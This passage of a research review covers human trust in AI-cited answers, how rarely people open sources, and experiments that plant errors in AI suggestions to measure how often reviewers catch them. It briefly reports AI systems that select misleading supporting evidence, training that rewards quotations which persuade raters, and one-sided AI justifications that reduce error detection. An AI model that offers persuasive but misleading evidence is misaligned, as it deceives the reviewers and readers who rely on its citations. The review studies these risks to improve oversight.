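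Research on AI answers gives more reason to doubt that people's preferences depend on whether a source supports the claim. In *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025), users asked their own questions, compared two AI answers with web citations, and cast about 12,000 votes. An AI judge then checked the citations in about 800 of the conversations. Answers with more supporting citations tended to win (coefficient 0.29), but so did answers with more irrelevant citations (0.27). The number of citations that contradicted the answer had no significant association with winning. These are correlations, so users may have liked something else about heavily cited answers, but they give no evidence that users distinguished supporting citations from irrelevant ones.

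Researchers had different preferences. In *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026) analysed 12,249 comparisons by researchers of answers to scientific questions. The researchers tended to prefer answers with fewer citations, drawn from a wider range of sources. An increase of one standard deviation in the number of citations was associated with a 3.5-point fall in an answer's chance of being preferred. In a second dataset, of only 169 comparisons, annotators also marked down answers whose citations didn't match their reference lists.

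That second result suggests that some experts look at citations closely enough to spot a formal error, but it does not show that they read the sources, although they had access to them. Hou and colleagues point out that such studies often leave the criteria for a good answer vague, and that even experts can take shortcuts when judging citations. Using AI judges would not obviously solve this. When the researchers swapped the web links among an answer's references, so that titles led to the wrong pages, four AI judges' preference for that answer fell by only 2 to 4 percentage points.

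Preferences can also differ from Wikipedia's standards. In *Seeing Like an AI* (2024), participants compared AI and human edits meant to make Wikipedia text more neutral, and judged the AI's version more neutral 70% of the time. However, the AI was more likely to make changes that Wikipedia's editors had not made than to miss changes they had. The participants may have been right about neutrality, but a high preference score does not show whether the AI followed Wikipedia's rules.

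### Searching only for agreement

SIDE treats the claim as true and searches for a page that supports it, so if the claim is false, it searches for a page with the same error. A web page that had copied the claim from Wikipedia would match it especially well.

Petroni and colleagues acknowledge this assumption and explain why it is hard to remove. To recognise a false claim, a model would need examples of claims paired with sources that contradict them, and Wikipedia's citations don't provide any. They suggest treating a failed search as a warning, since SIDE may find no good source because none exists. This would help with obscure made-up claims, but sources repeating popular misconceptions are easy to find online.

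Earlier systems that quoted their sources had a similar problem. In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) trained an OpenAI model to browse the web, answer questions and quote the passages it used. People compared pairs of answers, using the quotations to judge accuracy without doing their own research. They preferred the best model's answers 56% of the time over answers written by people using the same browser. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed around common misconceptions, 75% of the model's answers were true, a higher share than for the model without a browser but lower than for humans.

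*Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) describes GopherCite, a DeepMind model that backed each answer with an exact quotation. Raters marked an answer as supported if the quotation convinced them that the whole answer was true. On a set of factual questions, they judged 80% of answers both plausible and supported. After testing the model on TruthfulQA, however, Menick and colleagues concluded that claims with supporting evidence are not always true, and that the model could select misleading evidence even from authoritative sources. A rater can confirm that a quotation agrees with an answer without learning that the next paragraph of the source contradicts it.

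This matters more when a system learns from the raters' choices, as both of these did, because training then rewards quotations that convince raters, including misleading ones they fail to question. SIDE learned from existing citations, so it avoided this problem, though it could still pick up the editors' mistakes.

### What became of SIDE

SIDE does not seem to have gone into regular use on Wikipedia, though its code remains public. When Meta announced SIDE in July 2022, it expected human editors to review and approve the suggestions, but described the system as a research project in which the Wikimedia Foundation was not a partner. Petroni and colleagues hoped to combine it with tools such as Citation Hunt, which shows volunteers claims that lack a reliable source. *Wikipedia at 24*, a later overview from the University of Edinburgh, still treated SIDE's practical usefulness as an open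 question.

Editors can now ask general AI search tools for sources instead. One editor interviewed for *LLMs in Wikipedia* (2025) complained that Perplexity, an AI search engine, sometimes gave no sources and sometimes gave "unreliable junk commercial websites". Crowd workers comparing two passages could well prefer such a website if it had a sentence that matched the claim exactly, even though an editor who opened the page would reject it.

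## Experiments on trust in cited answers and on how often people open the sources

The crowd workers who compared SIDE's sources with Wikipedia's saw a passage from each. Users of chatbots and AI search engines usually see only a number or a link beside the answer and choose whether to open the source. Most don't open it, yet they trust an answer more when it has citations.

### Citations and trust

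In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 online participants ask a chatbot ten questions of their own and rate their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. GPT-4 wrote the answers, and each participant saw no citations, one per answer or five per answer. For 110 of the people who saw citations, the links were the top Google results for the text of the answer. The remaining 87 got links from other people's questions, so an answer about the distance to the moon could cite a page about cooking.

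Average trust was 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. Both increases over no citations were statistically significant, but the difference between one citation and five was not. The users whose votes Miroyan and colleagues analysed did prefer answers with more citations, but they could compare two answers side by side, whereas each of Ding's participants always saw the same number of citations.

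Ding and colleagues conclude that even random citations raised trust. After adjusting for participants' backgrounds, they found that relevant links raised trust by 0.39 points and random links by about 0.13. The effect of random links is small enough to be chance, and they report no direct test of it across all answers. Their analysis also treats ten ratings from one person as if ten people had given them, which makes every difference look more certain than it is.

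Citations appeared as numbers in brackets, and resting the mouse on a number showed the web address. Ding and colleagues counted this as checking the citation. Participants did it for 193 of 1,976 cited answers (9.8%), and 83 of the 197 people who saw citations did it at least once. The share who read a source was probably lower, because an address reveals little about a page and a mouse can cross a number by accident. Among people who saw five citations, 58% checked at least one, compared with 25% of those who saw one. Seeing five citations may make people more curious, but it also makes an accidental check more likely.

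These counts make it hard to explain why participants trusted answers with random links less than answers with relevant ones. The links looked identical until participants hovered over them, which they did for about one answer in ten, yet trust across the whole random-link group was 0.27 points lower. For hovering alone to produce that gap, trust in the checked answers would have had to fall by nearly three points. The random-link answers that participants checked still averaged 7.55 for trust, and trust in later answers did not fall significantly. Part of the gap may reflect chance differences between the people in each group.

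Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, found no such gap in a much larger experiment. They showed 4,927 American adults answers from Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above some search results, on nine subjects such as gun control and vaccines. Adding references increased people's trust and their willingness to share the answer, whether the references were valid, broken or invented. The increase in trust was larger among people without a college degree and significant for only three of the nine subjects. Together, the two experiments give good evidence that citations raise trust, but little evidence that people notice bad ones.

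### Doubt and checking

Participants in Ding's experiment gave lower ratings to answers whose citations they checked. The paper's abstract describes this as a decrease in trust when participants checked, but the researchers did not randomly assign participants to check. People may have lost trust after seeing an irrelevant web address, or they may have checked because they already doubted the answer. A strange answer could also have caused both the doubt and the check.

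The researchers' theory suggests that people who already distrust an answer are more likely to check it. It draws on the philosopher Annette Baier's idea that trusting someone means being willing not to monitor them. To find out whether checking itself lowers trust, an experimenter would have to make a randomly chosen half of the participants open the source before rating the answer.

In Li and Aral's experiment, people who trusted the AI's answers more opened sources more often, though they spent less time on each task. This is also only a correlation, but it suggests that some people click because an answer interests them rather than because they doubt it. Researchers therefore cannot tell from clicks alone whether someone was checking an answer.

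### Sources and reliance on wrong answers

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) measured how often people accepted wrong answers in an experiment with 308 people and eight factual questions. One question was whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. Participants saw an answer from a fictional AI called Theta, which was wrong half the time, and then gave their own. Some of Theta's answers came with an explanation, some with links to three sources, some with both and some with neither. Participants could open the links but were asked not to search the web themselves.

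The last column below applies the earlier idea of residual error to Theta's answers:

| Theta's answer came with | Accepted when right | Accepted when wrong | Share of accepted answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 67.2% | 78.2% | 53.8% |
| Explanation only | 78.2% | 82.8% | 51.4% |
| Sources only | 73.4% | 68.2% | 48.2% |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 49.0% |

Explanations made people more likely to accept Theta's answers, whether right or wrong. Sources without an explanation made people more likely to accept right answers and less likely to accept wrong ones. Even with sources, though, participants were wrong only slightly less often than the 50% they would have reached by accepting every answer. The questions were unusually hard because Kim and colleagues kept only those that most people in a pilot test got wrong.

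Some of the wrong explanations contradicted themselves. One stated that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People noticed such contradictions to some extent, but they still accepted 69.7% of the answers with contradictory explanations, compared with 83.3% of wrong answers with consistent explanations.

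Participants opened at least one source in 25.8% of the cases where Theta provided them. When Theta was wrong, participants who opened a source answered correctly 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had sources but opened none and 19.5% when there were no sources. Participants chose whether to open sources, so part of the difference may be that more careful people opened them. Even those who opened a source accepted 63% of the wrong answers.

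### How both results can hold

Ding and colleagues found that citations raise trust, and Kim and colleagues found that sources reduce over-reliance. Both can be true because the studies measured different things. Ding's team asked how much people trusted an answer but did not record whether it was right. If most of the answers were right, the extra trust may have done no harm. Kim's team knew which answers were wrong and counted how often people accepted them.

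In Kim's experiment, adding sources to a wrong answer that had no explanation raised participants' average rating of its justification from 2.81 to 3.90 out of 7, even though fewer of them accepted the answer. Some participants used the links to discover that it was wrong.

The quality of the sources matters too. The sources Kim and colleagues used were all real, relevant to the question and mostly accurate, so a page about Brazil's population would contradict a wrong answer about it. A random or broken link gives the reader nothing to correct the answer with. Kim and colleagues warn that poor sources might increase over-reliance by making an answer look more trustworthy.

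This limits what their result implies for AI-suggested citations. A reviewer who opens a suggested page can find, much as Kim's participants could, that it does not support the claim. But a tool such as SIDE searches only for pages that support the claim, so the page may repeat a false claim instead of correcting it.

### How often people open sources

Records of ordinary searches show even less checking than the experiments do. Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, analysed a month of browsing by 900 American adults in March 2025, covering 68,879 Google queries. About 18% of searches produced an AI Overview, and people clicked on a source cited in the overview in only about 1% of visits to those pages. They also clicked on ordinary results less often when there was an overview (8% of visits, compared with 15% without one),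 but the study was observational, so it cannot establish that the overview was the cause.

The 1% is probably a little low because Chapekis and colleagues counted only the first three cited links and collected the overviews in April, by which time some may have changed. On a phone, an overview may also show no sources until the user asks for more.

The Washington Post's readers opened cited sources far more often than Google users did. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble*, studied an experiment from late 2024 in which the newspaper gave some of the 37,561 readers who searched its website an AI answer citing up to five of its articles. After 14.3% of 24,683 searches, the reader's next step was to open a cited article, though some readers may have opened it from the ordinary results below the answer. People who search a newspaper's website are also often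 looking for something to read, whereas many Google users want a quick fact.

For their April 2026 conference paper, *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, Ouyang and Narechania observed 12 undergraduates using nine AI systems, including ChatGPT, Claude and Perplexity. The students read answers to set questions, such as why leaves change colour in autumn, and judged whether they were accurate. Nobody told them to look at the references. Hover and click rates stayed below 25% on every system, and ChatGPT had the highest, at about 22% for hovers and 12% for clicks. Satisfaction was mostly above 4 out of 5.

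The study had only 12 participants, so the differences between systems are weak evidence. Ouyang and Narechania also do not specify whether the click rates are shares of answers or of references. ChatGPT gave an average of 9.5 references per answer, so a click rate of 12% could mean that participants opened about one source per answer or one source per eight answers.

The studies measured different things, so their rates are only roughly comparable:

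| Study | What the researchers counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Chapekis and colleagues | Click on a source cited in a Google AI Overview | About 1% of visits |
| Ding and colleagues | Hover that showed a source's address | 9.8% of cited answers |
| Ouyang and Narechania | Click on a reference in ChatGPT | About 12% |
| Lee and colleagues | Opening a cited article straight after a search | 14.3% of searches |
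| Kim and colleagues | Click on at least one of three sources | 25.8% of answers with sources |

People differ widely in how often they open sources, which an average doesn't show. In Kim's experiment, 189 of 308 participants never opened a source, while 45 opened one every time they could.

People can also check an answer without using its citations. Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, gave 199 people six questions and a chatbot that answered half of them wrongly. A browser extension recorded the pages they visited. Of the participants, 82 consulted ordinary websites for all six questions and 63 for none. Participants reached only 1% of the ordinary pages through the chatbot's links, so counting clicks on citations would have missed nearly all of this checking. They may have checked more than they would in daily life, because they knew about the tracking and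 had a search button on every page.

Yazan and colleagues found that people who trusted chatbots less were more likely to consult ordinary websites. Whether the chatbot's answer was right or wrong did not significantly affect how likely participants were to consult these sites. Visiting more of them did not predict more correct answers either. The researchers had chosen questions on which online sources conflict, and participants could easily find a page that agreed with the wrong answer.

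### Readers and reviewers

None of these people had the job of approving a source, so they could use an answer and ignore its citations. A reviewer has to decide about the citation itself and will probably open sources more often. The rates above are therefore better treated as a rough lower limit for reviewers than as an estimate.

How often people open sources depends on the task and the setting. Before their main experiment, which was online, Kim and colleagues watched 16 people answer questions with ChatGPT while thinking aloud. These participants opened sources in 63.8% of the cases where ChatGPT provided them, compared with 25.8% in the online experiment. The researcher's presence and example prompts that suggested asking for sources probably encouraged them. Asking people to judge accuracy may have less effect, since the students in Ouyang and Narechania's study had that task and still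 left most references unopened.

Those students could judge an answer by whether it sounded right. A reviewer can take the same shortcut by accepting a source because the claim seems true, which is tempting for people who wrote the claim and already believe it. Bornmann and Leibel's explanation for errors in scholarly papers suggests that making someone responsible for a citation does not guarantee that anyone reads the source.

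If reviewers behaved like Kim's online participants, they would miss most errors. If they opened 26% of suggestions, chosen without regard to quality, accepted the rest, and caught 90% of the errors in the ones they opened, they would catch about 23% of all errors. The 90% is only an illustration, and measuring a real catch rate requires experiments that ask people to accept or reject suggestions with known errors.

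The findings about readers apply more directly to what happens after approval. Someone reading the finished text may trust a sentence more because it has a citation, but probably won't open the source. If readers clicked at the rate found for Google's AI Overviews, about 10 in every 1,000 would follow the link, and some of those would be looking for further reading rather than checking the claim. An unsupported citation that the reviewer misses could therefore stay in the text for a long time.

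## Experiments in which people accept or reject suggestions with planted errors

Researchers who plant errors among the suggestions can count both the errors people accept and the good suggestions they reject. Most of these experiments used material other than citations, such as emissions figures, school marks and photographs of meals. Only one included fabricated references, so most of the results apply to citations only by analogy.

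### Checking an AI's figures against a table

The largest of these experiments resembles citation review because people compared a stated fact with its source. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, showed 2,784 paid online workers ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. Each table came with a sentence such as "The 2020 Scope 3 emissions are 533, according to the AI", which the worker marked correct or incorrect. (Scope 3 emissions come from a company's suppliers, travel and so on, rather than from the company itself or the electricity it buys.) The researchers wrote these suggestions themselves and included the kinds of error that language models had made on such tables.

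The researchers varied three things at random. Half of the workers had to type in the right value whenever they rejected a suggestion, while the others only had to click. Half saw three right suggestions at the start, and half saw three wrong ones. Half could win a £0.75 bonus on top of a £1.95 fee by finishing in the most accurate tenth. Only the last seven tables counted towards the results, and four of them had wrong suggestions.

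Workers judged about two thirds of the seven suggestions correctly. Someone who accepted everything would have scored 43%, and someone who rejected everything 57%.

Workers who had to type in the right value rejected fewer suggestions, both wrong and right. Their accuracy was 68%, compared with 66% for workers who only clicked, and a regression that adjusted for age, attitudes and other characteristics found no difference. The extra work seems to have made people more willing to accept suggestions without making them worse at telling right suggestions from wrong ones. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2026) mention in the abstract of the journal version that these workers accepted more wrong suggestions, but not that they also rejected fewer right ones.

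The effect was small, but the task required little extra work because the right number was usually in the table on the screen. Finding a better source takes much more work, so a citation tool that requires this before reviewers can reject a bad one might discourage rejection more. Beck and colleagues suggest having one group judge the suggestions and another correct those that fail. A citation tool could similarly let a reviewer reject a source and leave the search for a replacement to somebody else.

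Neither the early errors nor the bonus had a clear effect. Workers who began with three wrong suggestions were not noticeably more careful afterwards, perhaps because those who missed the early errors had no reason to become suspicious. The bonus may have been too small, or too hard to win, to change behaviour. Larger rewards did make people use explanations more in the maze experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues, so incentives can matter. The workers may also have been trying hard already. They spent nearly a minute on an average table, and some wrote to the researchers that they found the task interesting in itself.

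### Which errors people caught

The catch rate depended heavily on what was wrong. The last column of this table gives a rough equivalent for citations, which Beck and colleagues did not study:

| Planted error | Workers who caught it | Similar citation error |
|---|---|---|
| Altered digits | 82% | A wrong number copied from the source |
| Value for the wrong year or scope | About 77% | A figure for a different year or group of people |
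| Value that broke the task's rules | 31% | A source that does not cover what the claim covers |

Workers could find an altered digit by comparing two numbers, but they had to understand the rules to catch a value that broke them, such as the rule that a figure must cover the whole company. More than two thirds of workers missed this second kind of error, even though the rules were on the same screen. The 1980 opioid letter poses a similar problem because its patients were hospital inpatients.

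Workers also rejected good suggestions because they misunderstood the rules. For one table, from BlackBerry, the suggested value was right, but to confirm this, workers had to know the difference between two ways of counting emissions from electricity. Only 21% judged it correctly. A reviewer who doesn't know a field's conventions could reject a sound source for the same reason.

These rates may not apply to citations. The experiment used only ten tables, so a difference between kinds of error may partly be a difference between tables. Participants also always had the evidence in view, and reviewers who never open the source would catch far fewer than 77% of misplaced figures.

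If the four wrong suggestions that counted were one altered digit, one wrong year, one wrong scope and one broken rule, workers caught about 67% of them on average, close to the 70% used earlier to illustrate the formula for residual error. The overall accuracy then implies that workers rejected about a third of the right suggestions, largely because of the BlackBerry table, whereas the illustration assumed 10%. At these rates, review would cut an error rate of 10% to about 5%.

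Experts also miss subtle errors. *EduPanel* (2026) describes a test in which experts reviewed an AI's ratings of teaching videos after researchers had deliberately made some of the ratings wrong. The experts detected 29% of the ratings that were off by two points, 41% of those off by three and 55% of those off by four. A citation that slightly overstates its source is probably harder to catch than one that contradicts it, even for a specialist.

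### Attitudes to AI and the AI label

A week before the task, Beck and colleagues had surveyed 1,230 of the workers about their attitudes to AI. Those who viewed AI more favourably missed more errors. Attitudes predicted performance better than age, sex or ethnicity did. Sceptical workers were more accurate overall, although they also tended to reject more correct suggestions.

Sceptics may not be better reviewers in general. Four of the seven suggestions were wrong, so anyone inclined to reject suggestions would have been more accurate even without reading the tables more carefully. With a tool that is right nine times out of ten, the same inclination could remove more good sources than bad ones. The researchers also measured attitudes instead of assigning them, so something else about the sceptics may explain the difference.

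Beck and colleagues told every worker that the suggestions came from an AI, so their experiment can't show whether people would check a human colleague's figures more carefully. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, tested this with 1,339 teachers in Greece. Each teacher saw one student's exercise with a suggested mark of 5 out of 10, which the researchers attributed at random to a colleague or to an AI. The suggested mark was always wrong, because the fair mark was either 8 or 2. Teachers could easily work out the fair mark from a list showing which of the student's five answers were correct.

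When the suggested mark was too low, teachers' own marks were on average 1.38 points away from the fair mark if the suggestion was labelled as a colleague's and 1.58 points away if it was labelled as an AI's. That difference is about 14%, but Goulas and colleagues estimate it at 0.30 points, or 22%, after adjusting for differences between teachers. When the suggested mark was too high, the label made no significant difference, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out an effect of similar size.

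The AI label therefore seems to make people defer somewhat more in at least one situation, but the reason is unclear. Goulas and colleagues attribute most of the effect to teachers' belief in the AI's ability, yet they report that teachers rated human graders as more able than the AI, whether the mark was too low or too high.

### Making people think before they accept

*Cognitive forcing* means designing a task so that people have to think before they see or accept an answer. Doctors use checklists and pauses this way to avoid hasty diagnoses. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) applied the idea to AI advice. They showed 199 people photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient with the most carbohydrate. A simulated AI suggested replacements, but for a quarter of the meals it failed to identify that ingredient.

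Some participants saw the AI's suggestion and an explanation immediately. The forcing designs made others choose an answer before seeing the suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it, or click a button to ask for it. The three designs did not differ significantly from one another, so the table combines them. It covers only the choice of which ingredient to remove:

| Result | No AI | Immediate suggestion | Forcing design |
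|---|---|---|---|
| Right choice, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right choice, meals where the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI's wrong suggestion | – | 64% | 48% |

The forcing designs reduced over-reliance, but when the AI was wrong about a meal, people using them still did much worse than people who had no AI. The designs also didn't raise accuracy across all meals. Judging from the averages, people using them chose correctly for about 67% of the meals where the AI was right, compared with 72% for people who saw its suggestion immediately. That loss seems to have offset most of their gain on the meals where the AI was wrong.

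Buçinca and colleagues also report that forcing helped people who enjoy effortful thinking more than it helped others. On the meals where the AI was wrong, only this group improved significantly at giving the complete answer, which included the right replacement. Both groups improved by similar amounts at choosing which ingredient to remove.

Later tests of forcing have been less encouraging. In *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation*, Ashktorab, Desmond and colleagues (2025) asked 34 employees of a large company to answer questions about its personnel policies. The screen showed the policy document, typically about 550 words long, beside an AI's draft answer. In half of the tasks the draft was a hallucination that sounded relevant but was not supported by the document. This setup is unusually close to checking a citation.

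The researchers tried three forcing designs. One group had to write an answer before seeing the AI's, another had to read the document first, and a third had sentences resembling the draft highlighted for them. Each person did half the tasks with their group's design and half without it. Hallucinated drafts lowered the quality of the final answers from 5.77 to 4.34 out of 6, and none of the designs significantly reduced this drop.

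There may have been little room for improvement, since participants used text from only 13% of the hallucinated drafts, compared with 92% of the good ones. They were told to check the draft against a short document in front of them, and most did so successfully. With 11 or 12 people per design, the experiment may also have been too small to detect a moderate benefit.

Some participants neither accepted nor rejected a wrong draft. In answer to a question about paying for a hotel on a private trip, the AI wrongly said that the employee could use the company credit card. One participant kept this sentence and added the correct rule, that employees must use their own card. A citation reviewer could make the same mistake by adding a good source without removing the bad one. The claim would then have adequate support, but a reader who opened the bad source would not find it.

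*AI Watchdog* (2026) mentions another failure, in which three forcing methods did not reduce the influence of AI recommendations on 373 people's judgments of the risk that psychiatric patients would become violent. The methods failed most clearly among people who do not enjoy effortful thinking. A person forced to stop may still lack the knowledge or motivation to find the error.

### Asking for reasons

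A more promising method is to make people explain each decision. *Think Before You Accept* (Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec, 2026) tested this in a university data science course. Students wrote a short research proposal and received eight suggestions for improving it from GPT-4.1, which the researchers had instructed to make four sound and four flawed. One flawed suggestion recommended an invented or misapplied theory and cited fictitious references for it.

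In the main comparison, 65 students only accepted or rejected each suggestion, while 64 also had to write a brief reason for each decision. Students who gave reasons accepted 41% of the flawed suggestions and 86% of the sound ones, compared with 65% and 81% for the other students. The difference for sound suggestions was not significant. Writing reasons therefore raised the catch rate from 35% to 59% without raising the false rejection rate.

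About 31% of the students who had to decide on each suggestion separately, but without giving reasons, accepted all eight, compared with 32% of those who could accept the whole list with one click. Only 16% of those who wrote reasons accepted everything. An accept button beside every citation may therefore do little by itself to stop people from accepting every suggestion.

Among students who didn't accept everything, the median time for all eight decisions was about five minutes when they were asked for reasons and two minutes when they weren't. Tao and colleagues could not separate the effect of giving reasons from that of the extra time. Asking for a reason may also have hinted that something was wrong, although the students did not become more suspicious of the sound suggestions.

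Every student had already seen an on-screen notice that AI content can include mistakes. A warning may still have some effect. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias* (2026), 93% of people who were told about possible errors later reported noticing some, compared with 81.6% of the rest. However, people who report noticing errors may not have rejected the suggestions that contained them.

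The reasons students wrote about the invented theory are the most direct evidence on citations in these experiments. Only 14 of those who rejected it mentioned a factual problem. One had tried to verify the theory and thought that "the journal name itself sounds fabricated". The most common objection, from 24 students, was that the theory contradicted their argument or was irrelevant to it, and 18 of them gave no other reason. These students rejected a fabricated source without noticing that it was fabricated, and they might have accepted one that supported their argument.

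This is a serious weakness when a tool searches only for sources that agree with the writer. Tao and colleagues also worry that written reasons mainly help people who already know the subject, because several students recognised the false theory from what they had learned elsewhere. A more specific request, such as to confirm that the source exists and mark the supporting sentence, might help people who don't know the subject.

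The students' results may seem to conflict with those of Beck and colleagues, whose workers rejected fewer suggestions when the task required more work. The reason may be that the two experiments required work for different decisions. Beck's workers could avoid typing a number by accepting the suggestion, whereas Tao's students had to write something whether they accepted or rejected it. A citation tool that asks for reasons only after a rejection would be closer to Beck's design. Neither experiment tested requiring extra work only for acceptances.

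### Rejecting good suggestions

People also reject advice that would have helped them. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) combined ten datasets in which people judged items such as skin lesions, faked videos and news headlines with an AI's help. When people's own judgment differed from the AI's, they switched to its answer only 34% of the time if it was right, and kept their own answer 80% of the time if it was wrong.

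People caught 80% of the wrong suggestions, but they also kept their own answer in 66% of the cases where the AI was right, so they mostly stuck to what they already thought. Asking reviewers to judge first may protect them from bad suggestions because it makes them stick to their own answer, which also leads them to ignore good suggestions.

Berger and colleagues used the same data to simulate an alternative in which a person and the AI judge each case independently. If they agree, their answer stands. Otherwise, a second person decides without seeing the AI's advice. This was more accurate than ordinary AI advice in all ten datasets, by about 4.5 percentage points on average. It required a second person in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset.

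The higher accuracy could be misleading for citations, since the gain came from cases where the AI was right. When the AI was wrong, the alternative was about 12 points less accurate than ordinary advice, because the second person often made the same mistake as the AI and rejected its wrong answer only 47% of the time. Overall accuracy still rose because the AI was right in 77% of cases. An editor who thinks a bad citation does more harm than a missing good one might prefer ordinary advice, despite its lower overall accuracy. It would also be hard to keep the reviewer's judgment independent, because a reviewer who sees a suggested source already knows that the tool ranked it highly. A tool could avoid this by mixing its suggestions with lower-ranked sources and hiding which were which.

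People are much more willing to accept help when they know they don't have an answer. *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) studied 23 experienced quiz players competing in teams. On 1,440 questions, a team agreed on an answer, saw two AIs' answers with explanations and confidence scores, and then chose a final answer. The AIs' errors were not planted, but the researchers knew the right answers.

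The teams were right 42.8% of the time before seeing the AIs' answers and 81.7% afterwards. They missed 3.9% of their opportunities to replace a wrong answer with an AI's right one, and they gave up a right answer for an AI's wrong one in 1.7% of the cases where they had started with the right answer. Under-reliance was the more common mistake, although both rates were very low. For about half of the questions, the teams had no answer or one they were not confident in, and they then took an AI's answer 96.3% of the time. The teams were also keen competitors who could discuss each answer and learn over several rounds which AIs to trust.

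Teams did much worse when one of the two AIs repeated their wrong answer, failing to adopt the other AI's right answer 64.5% of the time. This may be the most relevant result for writers who want a source for a claim they already believe. If a tool returns one source that repeats their mistaken claim and another that contradicts it, they may take the first as confirmation and dismiss the second.

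Under-reliance usually does less visible damage in citation review than over-reliance. A reviewer who rejects a good source has to search again or leave the claim uncited, whereas a wrong source that gets through may mislead readers for years. But the loss can be large when most suggestions are good. If a tool suggests a good source for 90 of 100 claims and reviewers reject a fifth of those sources, they lose 18 usable citations, more than the 10 bad ones the tool proposed.

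### Known errors as a routine check

Beck and colleagues propose placing deliberately altered items throughout a task to see whether people notice them. An organisation could do this with citations by mixing a few known bad sources into the suggestions its reviewers receive and, before publication, removing any they accept. None of the experiments described here tested whether this makes reviewers more careful. It might, partly because people in visual searches missed fewer targets when targets were common.

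Planting errors would give a rough estimate of the catch rate even if it changed nobody's behaviour. If a reviewer caught 14 of 20 planted errors, the measured catch rate would be 70%, but the true rate could plausibly be between about 48% and 85%. Pooling results from several reviewers would narrow the range for the group.

The planted errors would also have to resemble the tool's real ones. Judging by the rates for emissions tables, reviewers catch four in five altered digits but fewer than one in three errors that require them to understand the source. A check that planted only altered digits might therefore overstate how many of the tool's errors reviewers catch.

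## Experiments comparing what the reviewer is shown

The workers who checked emissions figures all saw the same table. The designer of a citation tool can show the reviewer the whole source, a few passages from it, or an AI's explanation of why the source fits the claim. Passages have mostly done best in experiments comparing these options. People catch more of the AI's errors with passages than with explanations, and they read them faster than they read a whole document. However, a passage can leave out the part of the source that matters most.

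### A document, three passages or an explanation

Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), at the Australian research agency CSIRO, ran the comparison closest to citation review. They asked 162 people to check answers that an AI had extracted from three news articles about threatened animals. Each article had five answers, such as where a study took place and what it found, and on average 30% of the answers were wrong. The researchers had instructed a language model to write plausible wrong answers. For example, one article reported that feeding the predators of a rare grouse cut attacks on its nests from 53% to 22%. The wrong answer was a 35% rise in breeding success and a 70% drop in predator sightings.

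A third of the participants could open the whole article. Another third saw the three paragraphs that a keyword search ranked closest to the answer, and the rest saw an explanation written by an AI. The last two groups could not open the article.

| Result | Whole article | Three passages | AI explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per correct judgment | 45.8 seconds | 33.0 seconds | 25.4 seconds |
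| Answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Judgments that were correct | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Trust in the AI's answers (out of 7) | 4.1 | 4.3 | 5.4 |

Overall accuracy did not differ significantly among the groups. But people who saw explanations caught significantly fewer wrong answers than either of the other groups, and felt just as sure of their judgments. They also put more trust in the AI that had extracted the answers, although they didn't rate the explanations as more trustworthy than the other groups rated the articles or passages.

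Irons and colleagues designed the explanations to be one-sided, telling the model to "justify why this answer is appropriate" whether the answer was right or wrong. For some wrong answers, the model produced objections instead, and the researchers kept them. Participants, however, had read that a different AI would check each answer and explain why it thought the answer was correct or not, so they had good reason to treat the explanation as an independent check.

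The experiment is therefore strong evidence against tools that prompt a model to defend a suggestion. But it may overstate the harm from AI verdicts in general, because a model instructed to look for problems would probably have flagged more of the wrong answers.

### How accuracy can stay level while errors get through

Overall accuracy gives the same weight to accepting a wrong answer as to rejecting a correct one, so two groups can get similar scores but make different mistakes.

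The acceptance and accuracy figures are enough to work out roughly how many of each kind there were. Let *d* be the catch rate and *f* the false rejection rate, as before. With 30% of answers wrong:

accuracy = 0.7(1 − f) + 0.3d

acceptance = 0.7(1 − f) + 0.3(1 − d)

Subtracting the second line from the first removes *f* and leaves 0.6d − 0.3. For people who saw explanations, accuracy minus acceptance is −0.057, so *d* is about 0.4. The same steps give the other rates:

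| What people saw | Catch rate | False rejection rate | Wrong answers missed, of 30 | Good answers rejected, of 70 | Accepted answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole article | 74% | 9% | 8 | 6 | 11% |
| Three passages | 81% | 16% | 6 | 11 | 9% |
| AI explanation | 40% | 2% | 18 | 1 | 21% |

The groups made about 14, 17 and 19 mistakes in total per 100 answers, which is why their accuracy looked similar. But when people saw explanations, nearly all their mistakes were wrong answers they accepted.

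Overall accuracy would be even more misleading for a better tool. If only 10% of the answers were wrong and the acceptance rates stayed the same, people who saw explanations would be the most accurate, at about 92%, compared with 89% for the whole article and 84% for passages. But they would still accept six of every ten wrong answers. Out of every 100 answers, people who saw passages would reject about four more wrong ones than people who saw explanations, but also about 13 more good ones. An editor should prefer passages only if a bad citation does more than about three times as much harm as the loss of a good one. That seems likely on Wikipedia, where a bad citation may stay in an article for years.

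### Reading the evidence as well as the explanation

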